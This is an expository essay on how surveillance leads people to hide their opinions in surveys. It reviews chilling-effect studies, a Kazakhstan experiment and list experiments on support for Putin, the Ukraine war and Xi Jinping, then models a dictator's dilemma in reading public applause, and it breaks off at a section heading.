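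Penney describes the closest thing to an independent replication, in which Sören Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour straight after the leaks, but only briefly. His data ran only to January 2014, and Bing's users may differ from Google's.

All these studies are about reading. A student who decides not to look up dirty bombs may have no objection to her government and simply not want to look like a terrorist. Her caution shows that ordinary people adjust to being watched. That is part of the first step in the argument, which also requires that some people hide their disapproval.

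### Asking people whether they have changed

In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since Snowden's leaks. Among those who had heard of the surveillance, 17% said they had changed how they used search engines and 15% how they used social media.

A 2007 survey of Muslim Americans offers evidence against a chilling effect. According to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, 70.7% believed that the government was monitoring what Muslims did on the internet, yet 89.1% said they had not changed their own behaviour online. Perhaps they had nothing to hide and saw no reason to act as if they did. But telling a stranger that you now avoid certain websites suggests that you have something to hide, and people who think the government is listening have good reason to say that nothing has changed.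 Surveys can therefore understate the chilling effect.

### Reminding people at random

Experiments avoid the problem of separating the effect of surveillance from that of other events around June 2013. If a researcher randomly chooses who gets a reminder of surveillance, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their memories of the Boston Marathon bombing.

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff published an early study of surveillance and people's willingness to speak on social media in 2016. David Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) cites it as evidence that surveillance deters people from exchanging opinions, particularly on sensitive topics, and counts it among studies of what people intend to do. That is its main weakness, because people may not act as they say they would. In a later experiment, Stoycheff showed 540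 Americans a website notice about either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices made people uneasy, but only the one about tracking made them hold back.

Karpa's own experiment measured people's actual behavior. In November 2023, he recruited 5,025 people in Kazakhstan through social media advertisements and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read ordinary survey instructions, another read that the government could access information about their online activity, and the third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. Everyone then answered four questions, choosing "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer" for each.

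Kazakhstan is a serious place to study this. In January 2022, less than two years before the study, the authorities put down mass protests, leaving more than 200 people dead and thousands under arrest. Citizens must show identification to register a SIM card. In 2019 the government made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, which was active for only about three weeks.

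The reminder raised refusals on the three sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on refusals to answer a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not just make people tired of the survey. The journal's regression table gives the effect as 0.003, or 0.3 points, but this looks like a misprint, since the raw percentages agree with the text.

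| Is it justified to … | Refused, no reminder | Refused, after reminder | "Justified" among those who answered, no reminder | "Justified" among those who answered, after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in protests for political change? | 28.6% | 32.6% | 45% | 44% |
| Help Russia avoid Western sanctions? | 31.7% | 34.2% | 44% | 45% |
| Invade Ukraine, as Russia did? | 31.6% | 34.8% | 37% | 40% |

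Most of the effect comes from the question about protests. When Karpa analysed the questions separately, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant for the question about sanctions and only marginally significant for the one about Ukraine.

The last two columns, calculated from Karpa's percentages, matter most to a monitor. For every 1,000 people asked about protests, the reminder led to about 40 more refusals, with about 25 fewer people answering "justified" and 14 fewer answering "not justified". Because people on both sides went quiet, the balance among those who still answered hardly changed. The balance changed more on Ukraine, but it is unclear which answer is safe in a country that tries to stay on good terms with both Russia and the West. With roughly 1,700 people in each group, the margin of error on these shifts is about four points, so all three could be due to chance.

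Karpa argues that self-censorship leads polls in autocracies to overestimate support for the government. He may well be right, but his experiment supports this only weakly. The experiment is good evidence that reminding people of surveillance makes some of them stop answering, but it is much less clear that those who stop are mainly the government's critics.

### The people who follow foreign news

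About a third of Karpa's respondents followed at least some news from outside Kazakhstan. The reminder raised refusals among them by 6.1 percentage points. The increase among everyone else was 0.9 points, which is too close to zero to count as an effect.

Karpa's explanation is that informed people know which questions are dangerous. Someone who has read foreign reports about the arrests of January 2022 understands what answering a question about protests might lead to, while someone who watches only state television may see no more risk in it than in answering one about working hours.

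If he is right, the average understates the loss. People who follow several sources are more likely to know about a failing hospital or a corrupt governor, so theirs are the answers a monitor most needs.

This finding calls for caution. People who follow foreign news were generally about 12 points less likely than others to refuse. Even after the reminder, they answered more often than everyone else, so their share of the record shrank only slightly. "Foreign news" also includes Russian outlets, and only about a third of the Russian channels that respondents named were openly in opposition. People who get their news from Moscow are not obviously better informed about Kazakhstan. Education, another rough sign of being well informed, made no significant difference, with an effect of 3.9 points among graduates and 2.2 among others.

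Karpa raises another explanation for the small effect. People who follow only domestic news refuse to answer more often to begin with, and the easily frightened among them may already have been silent before he reminded them of anything. In that case the small effect would be a sign of more fear rather than less. His experiment cannot show whether someone doesn't react because she is unaware of the danger or because she never answers such questions.

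### A promise of encryption

The group that read about encryption refused about as often as the group that read nothing special, and the difference of 0.3 points was not significant.

In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa suggests that people may feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain. He also offers a simpler reason, that the promise of privacy was probably hard to believe in a country whose government is known for intercepting encrypted traffic. The survey paid respondents through their phone numbers, which in Kazakhstan can be traced to a name. A cautious respondent could also have noticed this and doubted that her answers were private, whatever the instructions said about encryption.

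He concludes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. One paragraph of text in one survey is not enough to establish this. Respondents had no way to check the promise, whereas someone who uses an encrypted messaging app for years, and sees that nothing happens to her or her friends, may come to trust it. But the result is discouraging for anyone who runs a survey. An employer who has read his staff's emails probably can't get honest answers just by writing "confidential" at the top of a form.

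### Switzerland, and some studies that found little

Karpa asked each person the sensitive questions once. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. Every three days, each participant received a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. There was a 70% chance that both mentioned data tracking. For example, one version of an article described new abortion bans in American states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them.

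After reading about tracking, participants felt less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being willing to search for information fell by 13%, which would lower a 60% probability to about 57%. Their odds of answering a personal question fell by 23%.

These effects are small, and surveillance may not have caused all of them. The articles about tracking raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. Some of those articles may have had an effect because they were more alarming. An article about women who fear for their medical data could make a reader reluctant to discuss abortion even if she never thinks about who is tracking her. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics because the tracking versions hadn't made people feel more watched, and this may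 have made the results look somewhat stronger.

There was little sign that the effect builds up. Participants who happened to receive more articles about tracking were less comfortable searching for information overall, but there was no statistically significant difference in how comfortable they were sharing opinions or personal details. In group discussions afterwards, some participants said they held back less in the study than they do in daily life because they trusted the university. If so, the experiment underestimates the effect.

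Festic and colleagues also list several earlier studies that found no effect or an unexpected one. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages from before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but people wrote as much as before and in the same tone. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Penney mentions a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online changed people's behaviour very little, although participants had partly chosen that risk themselves.

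Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents twice, before and after the national security law came into force, and found no direct drop in political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and those who feared it guarded their privacy more carefully and became more politically active. If that activity took place behind tighter privacy settings, the authorities would have seen less dissent even as it grew. But people who fear a security law may also be afraid to answer a survey about it honestly, so the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that people kept speaking.

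### Lived surveillance and pressure from peers

The reminder in Karpa's experiment added only three percentage points to the roughly 30% of respondents who refused to answer without it. Some of that 30% had no opinion, and some may have been afraid already. If a third of them were afraid, fear silenced about 10% of respondents without the reminder and 13% with it. If all of them were afraid, the figures are 30% and 33%. The experiment gives the same result in both cases because every group had lived through the same arrests and SIM card registration.

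People who distrust surveys altogether are missing as well. More than 28,000 people started Karpa's survey, and most of those who quit did so on the first pages. Only 25 left after reading one of the three texts, so the dropouts do not undermine the comparison between groups. But the experiment measures the effect of surveillance only on people willing to answer a stranger's political questions online.

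Reminding people of surveillance can also exaggerate its effect. Karpa's respondents had read about government access moments before they answered, while Preibusch's results suggest that people forget about it in daily life. How these effects balance over years is still unknown. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews the recent research and concludes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion remain unsettled.

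Friends and neighbours can silence people without government involvement. Hampton and colleagues (2014) asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Snowden's leaks. People were more willing to do so in person than on social media, and those who thought others disagreed with them were less willing to discuss the leaks anywhere, even at dinner, where the NSA was presumably not monitoring them. Oz and Yanik (2024) found a different pattern among 484 Turkish users of X. Those who felt more watched by the government were less willing to speak out, but whether they thought the majority agreed with them made no difference. Both studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show what caused the silence. People who are nervous by temperament, for example, may both feel watched and say little.

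The cause of the silence matters to a monitor that wants honest answers. If people fear the monitor, it can at least try to watch or punish them less. But if they fear one another, it could stop watching altogether and they would still not voice those opinions in public.

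## How surveys measure hidden dissent, and how much they find

Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan measured how many more people refused to answer after a reminder of surveillance, but not how many were already hiding their views. Measuring that requires an estimate of what people would say if nobody could trace their answers to them. Promising confidentiality did not make people in Kazakhstan more willing to answer. Political scientists often use a method in which people never state the sensitive opinion, so it does not rely on such promises.

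### Counting statements

The method is called a list experiment. Suppose a pollster divides 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. She shows the first group four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I like fish", and asks each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 2.10. The second group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I support the president", and its average is 2.75. Apart from chance, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average, so the extra 0.65 must come from the fifth statement, and about 65% of people support the president. If 80% say they support him when asked directly, the direct question overstates his support by 15 points.

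If a man in the second group answers "three", the pollster can't tell what he thinks of the president. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* gives a classic example from the American South, where people counted how many things on a list would make them angry, such as a higher tax on gasoline. Adding "a black family moving in next door" to the list raised the average from 1.95 to 2.37, so about 42% would have been angry about it.

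The method doesn't protect people who agree with all the statements or none of them. A critic who rejects all five would have to say "zero" to answer truthfully, and anyone who saw his form would know what he thinks of the president. If he says "one" to be safe, the pollster ends up counting him as a supporter. Pollsters try to prevent this by choosing the harmless statements so that few people will accept or reject all of them.

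### A wide margin of error

This protection makes the results much less precise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, work out by how much. For a sample of N people, the variance of the estimate is roughly

- q(1 − q) / N for a direct question,
- (p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C) / N for a list experiment.

q is the share of people who say they support the president, and p is the share who really do. V is the variance in the number of harmless statements people agree with, and C is the covariance between that number and real support. In past experiments, V averaged 0.75 and C 0.025. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the numerator is 0.24 for the direct question and 3.35 for the list experiment, about 14 times as much. A pollster would need about 28,000 people for a list experiment as precise as a direct poll of 2,000.

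In the invented example, the president's estimated support of 65% has a margin of error of 8 points, so the 15-point gap could be anywhere from 7 to 23 points.

A biased direct question can therefore come closer to the truth than an unbiased list experiment. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the article's figures, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents has a smaller typical error than direct questioning only when the direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. Comparing groups is harder, and a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a good chance of detecting that the rich support the president less than the poor do only if the real difference is more than 20 points.

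### Why a longer list can lower the count

The arithmetic also assumes that both groups treat the harmless statements the same way, but people tend to undercount when a list is longer. Adding a very popular politician to a list of politicians may also make the others look less appealing.

Suppose this undercounting lowers the second group's average by 0.10 in the invented example. Without it, the average would have been 2.85 and the president's estimated support 75%, so only 5 of the 15 points would come from people hiding their views. Survey researchers call this artificial deflation, and it is dangerous because it looks the same as fear in the results.

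When a list experiment gives a lower figure than a direct question, researchers can check whether fear is the cause by adding a placebo, an item that nobody has a reason to lie about. If the list experiment gives a lower figure for the placebo too, fear is probably not the cause.

### Putin and Castro

In January 2015 the Levada Center, a Russian polling firm, interviewed about 1,600 people for a study by four American-based political scientists. One group said how many of three politicians they supported: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The average was 1.11. Another group, whose list also included Vladimir Putin, averaged 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. Asked directly, 86% said they supported him, a difference within the margin of error. A second list, of past Russian and Soviet leaders, gave 79%, and the results in March were similar. In *Is Putin's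 popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues put his support at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said openly.

The researchers used Fidel Castro as a placebo because Russians know him well but have little reason to fear him. When asked directly, 60% said they supported him, while the list experiment put his support at 51%. That nine-point gap is as large as Putin's, so the longer list, rather than fear, may explain all of Putin's gap. But when the researchers used a list of personal characteristics, the experiment gave the correct share of people over 55, so the problem seemed to lie in lists of politicians.

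Fear could also have pushed the results the other way. In January, 33% of those shown Putin's name alongside past leaders said they supported exactly one person on the list. If all of them really supported nobody and said "one" to be safe, Putin's true support was only 47%. PONARS Eurasia considers this implausible, since it would mean that nobody in Russia supported only Putin from the list.

The researchers repeated the study after Russia had become more repressive. Security services poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him when he came home in January 2021. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports the new results, along with more placebos, including Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who ran for president as a Communist.

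| Date | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiments | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
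| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% | 21–29 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23–40% | 14–31 |

Frye and colleagues think it more plausible, though not certain, that the longer list lowered the count for every leader, and that Putin was about as popular as the polls showed. Taken alone, the results for Putin would suggest that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him, and that he had lost his majority in March 2021. By the same reasoning, a fifth of Russians would also have been pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev.

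Navalny's row doesn't fit this explanation easily. Supporting him openly was risky, so the list experiment should have given a higher figure than the direct question, but it was barely higher. If the longer list lowered his figure by 20 points too, his real support was around 43%, and about half of his supporters were hiding it. So if deflation affects every politician equally, there was still plenty of hidden dissent in Russia in 2021, but it shows in the answers about Navalny rather than those about Putin.

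Deflation may also vary between politicians, in which case these experiments cannot establish anyone's popularity. One theory is that careless respondents pick numbers at random, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. That could help explain Putin's figures, but not Grudinin's, which fell from 30% to 18%, further from 50%.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, provided the method's faults stay the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points when people were asked directly. In the list experiments that used past leaders, it rose from under 50% to 63%, so at least some of the rise was probably real.

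These surveys, including their list experiments, also miss anyone who would not talk to Levada. Its cooperation rate was between 43% and 54% in the later rounds.

### The war in Ukraine

*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports a survey of 3,000 Russians, conducted on 4 April 2022 on Toloka, an online platform that pays people for small tasks. The list experiment used three items, which were monthly payments to poor families, legalising same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. Half of the respondents also saw a fourth, "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". The experiment put support for the war at 53%, while 68% of those who had seen the shorter list said they supported it when asked directly.

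Deflation could account for some of these 15 points, but it does not easily explain why the gap appeared mainly among people who said they avoid risks. In that group, 66% supported the war when asked directly and 46% did in the list experiment. Among people who said they were willing to take risks, the two figures were almost the same. A longer list should lower the count for both groups, whereas fear should affect the cautious more. This comparison is therefore better evidence of hidden dissent than the overall gap, though splitting the sample makes it less precise.

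*Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports a second survey, in which 71% of respondents said they supported the war when asked directly, while the list experiment estimated support at 61%. The gap was especially large among people who got most of their news from television. 87% of them openly said they supported the war, but the list experiment put their support at about the same level as everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think these people were partly conforming to what they took to be the accepted view. If so, they were hiding their opinions, but not necessarily because they feared the police.

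The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than Russia as a whole. When the researchers adjusted the April results for gender, age and education, support rose to 71% under direct questioning and 61% with the list, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 10. Older and less educated people supported the war more and had less to hide. The researchers have little confidence in this adjustment, because online workers may be unusual in other ways.

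Readers objected that a cautious critic of the war would still count it among the items he supported. Few people seem to have agreed with everything out of caution, since only 3% of those who saw all four items agreed with all of them. But Chapkovski and Schaub accept that some respondents may still have hidden their views, in which case real support was below even the lower figure.

### China

Polls in China usually find that around nine in ten people trust the central government, but list experiments there have produced conflicting evidence about how accurate those polls are. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2023) surveyed 1,602 people online in spring 2018, soon after China abolished presidential term limits. They compare their results with Wenfang Tang's, from face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample in 2012–13. In June and November 2020, researchers asked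 about Xi Jinping by name in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each.

| Survey | What people were asked about | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiment | Gap in points | Share of non-supporters who hid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4 | 33% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 | 59% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 | 16% |
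| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Ending the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 | 36% |
| Online surveys, 2020 | Xi's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 | About 80% |

The last column divides the gap by the share of people who, according to the list experiment, are not supporters. When approval is high, even a modest gap can hide a large share of the non-supporters. A government that trusted the direct answers from 2020 would think that about 6% of the public did not support Xi. In the list experiments, the figure was 30% to 35%. Not all of these people oppose him, because someone who is indifferent would also leave the statement out of her count.

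Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) found gaps of 16 to 22 points in an online survey. Nicholson and Huang report that the version published in 2019 found a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government. A survey by Li, Shi and Zhu found a gap of 28 points for trust in national leaders.

### Why results for the same country differ

Chance may explain much of the disagreement. Nicholson and Huang estimate that 76.7% trust the central government, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points, a range that includes both Tang's 4 points and Robinson and Tannenberg's 25.

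Tang's small gap may also mean that his list didn't protect people well. Interviewers in China have noticed respondents counting statements on their fingers, which could give away the answer. Some of Tang's harmless statements were also easy to check, such as whether someone goes to a sports match every week. A frightened person who sees through the list will lie just as she would if asked directly. The gap will then be close to zero, and she will look honest.

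People who take surveys online answer without an interviewer watching, but they tend to be younger and better educated than the population as a whole. The 2020 surveys used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province, and still found a large gap. This makes it less likely that the earlier online results came only from unusual samples, although people who join internet panels may differ from the rest of the population in ways that quotas do not capture.

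How much people exaggerate their support also depends on the question. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, the same people exaggerated their trust in local government by 5 points and their support for ending the term limit by 23. Even in the list experiment, where people could answer safely, most trusted the central government, but the researchers found no majority for letting a president stay indefinitely.

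Answers also depend on how directly a question concerns the leader. In the 2020 list experiments, 65% to 70% supported Xi's leadership, but only slightly more than 50% agreed that China's system of government was best. People may like Xi more than the system he runs. Or they may have been afraid to leave him out of their count even though nobody could be sure they had done so, in which case his real support was lower than the experiments found.

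Part of the gap in China may come from deflation. In Russia between 2015 and 2021, lists lowered the count for Castro by 9 to 22 points. If they lowered it by as much in China, a 26-point gap would shrink to between 4 and 17 points.

### Who hides most

Robinson and Tannenberg found that wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents hid their views most. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, people with high incomes exaggerated their trust more than those with low incomes. Wealthier people may hide more because they have more to lose. People who tend to change their behaviour to make a good impression also exaggerated their trust in the central government more, which suggests that some of them were following a social norm rather than avoiding punishment.

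When asked directly in the 2020 surveys, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority group, to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, however, support was about 20 points higher among the Han than among minorities. If the list experiments are right, a government that relied on direct answers would mistake the people it represses most for its most loyal citizens. All these comparisons are between subgroups within surveys that were already imprecise, so they should count for less than the overall gaps.

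### Many countries together

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, on subjects from drug use to racism. In 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes, people claimed an average of 14 points more support when asked directly than in the list experiment (with a margin of error from 7 to 21 points). This gap was larger than for most other subjects. People overstated voting by about 7 points, for example, though that result could be due to chance.

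The gaps vary widely around the 14-point average. According to the model, half of the true gaps probably lie between about 5 and 24 points, and a new study could plausibly find anything from minus 14 to plus 42. Knowing that a country is authoritarian is therefore not enough to justify correcting its polls by 14 points.

Most of these studies were also done before researchers took much notice of artificial deflation. One way to gauge its effect is to look at 13 other studies in the collection, where the sensitive item was criticism of a regime rather than support for it. There, the list experiments found 8 points more criticism than direct questions did. Deflation makes hidden support look smaller and hidden criticism harder to find. If fear has the same effect on both kinds of question, call it f, and deflation lowers every list estimate by d, then

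f + d = 14 and f − d = 8,

so f is 11 points and d is 3. This is only a rough check, since fear need not affect both kinds of question equally and both averages are uncertain. But it suggests that deflation does not explain the whole gap.

Unpublished results could reduce it further. Many researchers told Blair and colleagues that they had run a list experiment, found nothing and not tried to publish it.

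### Counting the people who say "don't know"

List experiments need a new survey in each country. Shen and Truex wanted a measure that worked with existing polls, so they looked at how often people in the World Values Survey gave no answer. For each country, they averaged the share of people who didn't answer three questions about the regime (on confidence in the government, democracy and human rights) and subtracted the average for three harmless questions (on trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television). If an average of 9% skip the regime questions and 4% skip the harmless ones, the country's score is 0.05. The subtraction is meant to remove non-answers from people who have no opinions or dislike surveys.

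The average score was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one person in a hundred. A few countries accounted for most of the difference. China scored high in 2001, 2007 and 2012, and Morocco, Egypt and Jordan did in some years. Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. These results led Shen and Truex to doubt that people in most autocracies feign support on a large scale.

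The trouble is that refusing to answer can itself look disloyal. Suppose the possible answers run from 1, for no confidence in the government, to 5, for a great deal, and that the government regards "don't know" as a 3. A critic would like to answer 1. Let c be how much she minds misstating her view and d how much she fears displeasing the government, and suppose that both kinds of discomfort grow with the square of the distance. Her best answer is then

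(c × 1 + d × 5) / (c + d).

If c is 0.3 and d is 0.1, she answers 2, which is mild criticism. If d rises to 0.3, she answers 3 and says she doesn't know. If d rises to 0.9, she answers 4 and claims quite a lot of confidence. As her fear increases, her stated answer moves from criticism to "don't know" and then to support.

A computer simulation based on this idea compared 1,000 democracies and 1,000 autocracies, whose citizens all had the same range of true opinions. Their average scores on Shen and Truex's index were almost the same, at 0.025 and 0.029. In one highly repressive state, 42% of people were critics but nobody gave a critical answer, and it scored the same as a democracy where people spoke fairly freely.

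In real surveys, the share of people who don't answer a question can be a misleading measure of fear. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 2% didn't answer the question about confidence in the government, which suggests little fear, but fewer than 3% expressed a lack of confidence. Britain and Iraq also had few non-answers, yet many people there criticised their governments. Pakistan in 2001 had many non-answers, but more than half of its respondents said they had little or no confidence, so they can't have been very afraid to say so.

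Across countries, people report more confidence in their government where there is less freedom of expression, but Shen and Truex's index does not rise consistently with reported confidence or with limits on expression. A low rate of refusals is therefore weak evidence of honesty, though this pattern doesn't prove that people in repressive countries are lying, since propaganda or prosperity could make them sincerely more confident. A high rate is more informative, especially where a reminder of surveillance raises it, as in Kazakhstan. Even then, it can't be used to determine how many of the people who did answer gave false answers.

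### How large the overstatement is, and where

In authoritarian regimes, recorded support probably exceeds private support by around 10 percentage points on average, and perhaps by 15. A gap of that size can make a minority look like a majority when opinion is closely divided, as may have happened with China's term limit, but it cannot by itself explain approval of 80% or 90%. In most of the surveys from Russia and China, a majority still supported the leader or the government when people could answer indirectly. The main exceptions are the estimates for Putin in 2021, which the results for Castro make hard to believe.

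The size of the error varies too much for a single correction. In Russia in 2015 it may have been close to zero, and since then the experiments have been too unreliable to give a firm figure for Putin. The dissent they miss may be among Navalny's supporters or, after February 2022, among opponents of the war. In China, online list experiments found gaps of roughly 14 to 29 points for the central government and its leaders, and the country's scores on Shen and Truex's index are among the highest, so two methods with different weaknesses both point to hidden dissent there. The gaps for Putin since 2020 have been about as large, but so have some for Castro.

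Unlike the rulers of many milder autocracies, China's ruler also faces no election. Shen and Truex found that scores on their index were 2 to 4 points lower where the ruler faced some kind of election, possibly because people there are used to hearing an opposition. A regime's level of violence was a much weaker predictor. But their index misses people who lie, who should be most common where fear is greatest. The harshest governments rarely let independent researchers run surveys, and any polls they commission in secret depend on the same frightened respondents. The overstatement could be larger in North Korea than in China, but nobody has measured it there.

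## What a ruler can learn from public approval

On 21 December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke to a rally in Bucharest that his regime had scripted. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*, the regime had bused in workers and soldiers and told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing. Romanian television showed the speech live. Soon after he began, a roar came from the crowd. According to Romania's public broadcaster on Google Arts & Culture, he said "Hello!" a few times, the broadcast went off the air, and people booed when he asked them to take their seats calmly.

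He had already had a warning days earlier, when his security forces fired on protesters in the city of Timişoara. According to EBSCO's *Ceauşescu Is Overthrown in Romania*, he returned to Bucharest on 20 December and went on the radio that evening to blame hooligans working with foreign imperialists. The Caravan puts the crowd he faced the next day at over 100,000, most of them workers who had to attend. Even if they had clapped on cue, he would have learned only that they were still following orders.

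### Wintrobe's dilemma

*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) starts from the problem that a dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he demands it. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and their envoys begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero concluded from this that only the Greeks really listened to music.

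Wintrobe adds that fear makes the problem worse, because people who feel more threatened are less willing to say anything that might displease the ruler, so the ruler knows less about what they think. Wintrobe concludes from this that more powerful dictators have more reason to be afraid.

Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan and the list experiments in authoritarian countries give some support to the premise about fear, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Ignorance endangers a ruler only if he needs the knowledge to survive, and a ruler with enough police may be safe without it.

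### How much applause is worth

Gehlbach and colleagues model the dilemma as a game between a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the public really supports the ruler. Let p be the probability that he is popular, before anyone has heard from the public. The public always applauds a popular ruler and applauds an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression because more people would rather pretend than risk punishment.

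Imagine 1,000 rulers with p = 0.3. The 300 popular ones all get applause. If q is 0.5, so do 350 of the 700 unpopular ones. A ruler who hears applause is therefore one of 650, of whom 300 are popular, so the chance that he is popular is 46%. In general it is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If the public never applauds an unpopular ruler (q = 0), applause proves that the ruler is popular. If it applauds an unpopular ruler 90% of the time (q = 0.9), applause raises the chance that he is popular only from 30% to 32%. Jeers are always reliable in the model because the public jeers only unpopular rulers.

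After hearing from the public, the ruler decides whether to call out his security forces. If he does, he keeps power, but at a cost. That cost is lower in a more repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

Suppose that power is worth 1 to either side and that the opposition gives up 0.4 to mount a challenge. The opposition then stays at home as long as it thinks the ruler is at least 60% likely to be popular. Among the 1,000 rulers, 300 popular ones get applause, so the opposition stays at home only if no more than 200 unpopular ones get it too. The table applies this to three regimes, using invented values for q and the loss from calling out the forces.

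| Repression | q | Cost of calling out the forces | Chance he is popular, after applause | What happens after applause | Chance he keeps power overall | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 68% | No forces, no challenge | 100% | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 46% | No forces, and the opposition challenges | 65% | 0.41 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% | Forces, no challenge | 100% | 0.90 |

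Under low repression, applause is believable enough to keep the opposition at home, so the ruler has no dilemma. Under middling repression, the opposition no longer believes it. The ruler could call out his forces for a payoff of 0.3, but he values a 46% chance of surviving without them more, so he doesn't call them out. Under high repression, he doesn't believe the applause either, and force has so little downside for him that he uses it whether he needs it or not. At all three levels, he calls out his forces whenever he hears jeers.

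So Wintrobe is right about a ruler who moves from low to moderate repression, whose chance of keeping power falls from 100% to 65%, but wrong about one who goes further. Under high repression, the ruler knows almost nothing about public opinion, but he is safe again. He is also better off than under low repression, where people often jeered and each jeer forced him into an expensive show of strength.

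The model treats force as more reliable than it is. In Bucharest, attempts to break up the crowd after the speech only moved the demonstrators to the university. The model also uses one number for how repressive a regime is, so a ruler in the model cannot strengthen his police without also frightening people into more applause. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a replication that confirms the algebra, notes that the model assumes q rises with repression, so it cannot be used as evidence that q does.

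### Elections the ruler might lose

In an extension of the model, a ruler who has been applauded can hold an election that he only partly controls, for example by choosing which opponents may run and where observers may go. The best design for him is one he always wins if he is popular and sometimes wins if he isn't.

How often an unpopular ruler can win an election depends on what the opposition will believe. In the middling regime, 350 of the 650 applauded rulers are unpopular. If 200 of them win, along with all 300 popular ones, a winner is 60% likely to be popular and the opposition accepts the result. An applauded ruler's chance of surviving without calling out his forces rises from 46% to 77%. The other 150 unpopular rulers lose the election and then power. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile as dictators who had to step down after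 losing a vote.

If repression were high, the opposition would still accept only 200 unpopular winners, but 630 unpopular rulers would receive applause. An unpopular ruler could therefore win only 32% of the time, compared with 57% in the middling regime, and would do better to call out the forces. This fits the apparent rarity of such elections in the harshest dictatorships. Ceauşescu's Romania held elections with only approved "national front" candidates on the ballot, so winning them could not have convinced anyone.

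These elections do not necessarily make a regime less repressive. Without them, a ruler may limit repression to the highest level at which the opposition still believes public approval is sincere. An election can restore some of that belief, which lets him repress more. The published abstract by Gehlbach and colleagues stresses this result, which holds only where a repressive state is neither too easy nor too hard to build. Where it is easy to build, a ruler who can hold such elections may choose less repression instead. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* points out that nobody has measured where the line between these two cases falls for a real regime.

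### Uninformed or deceived

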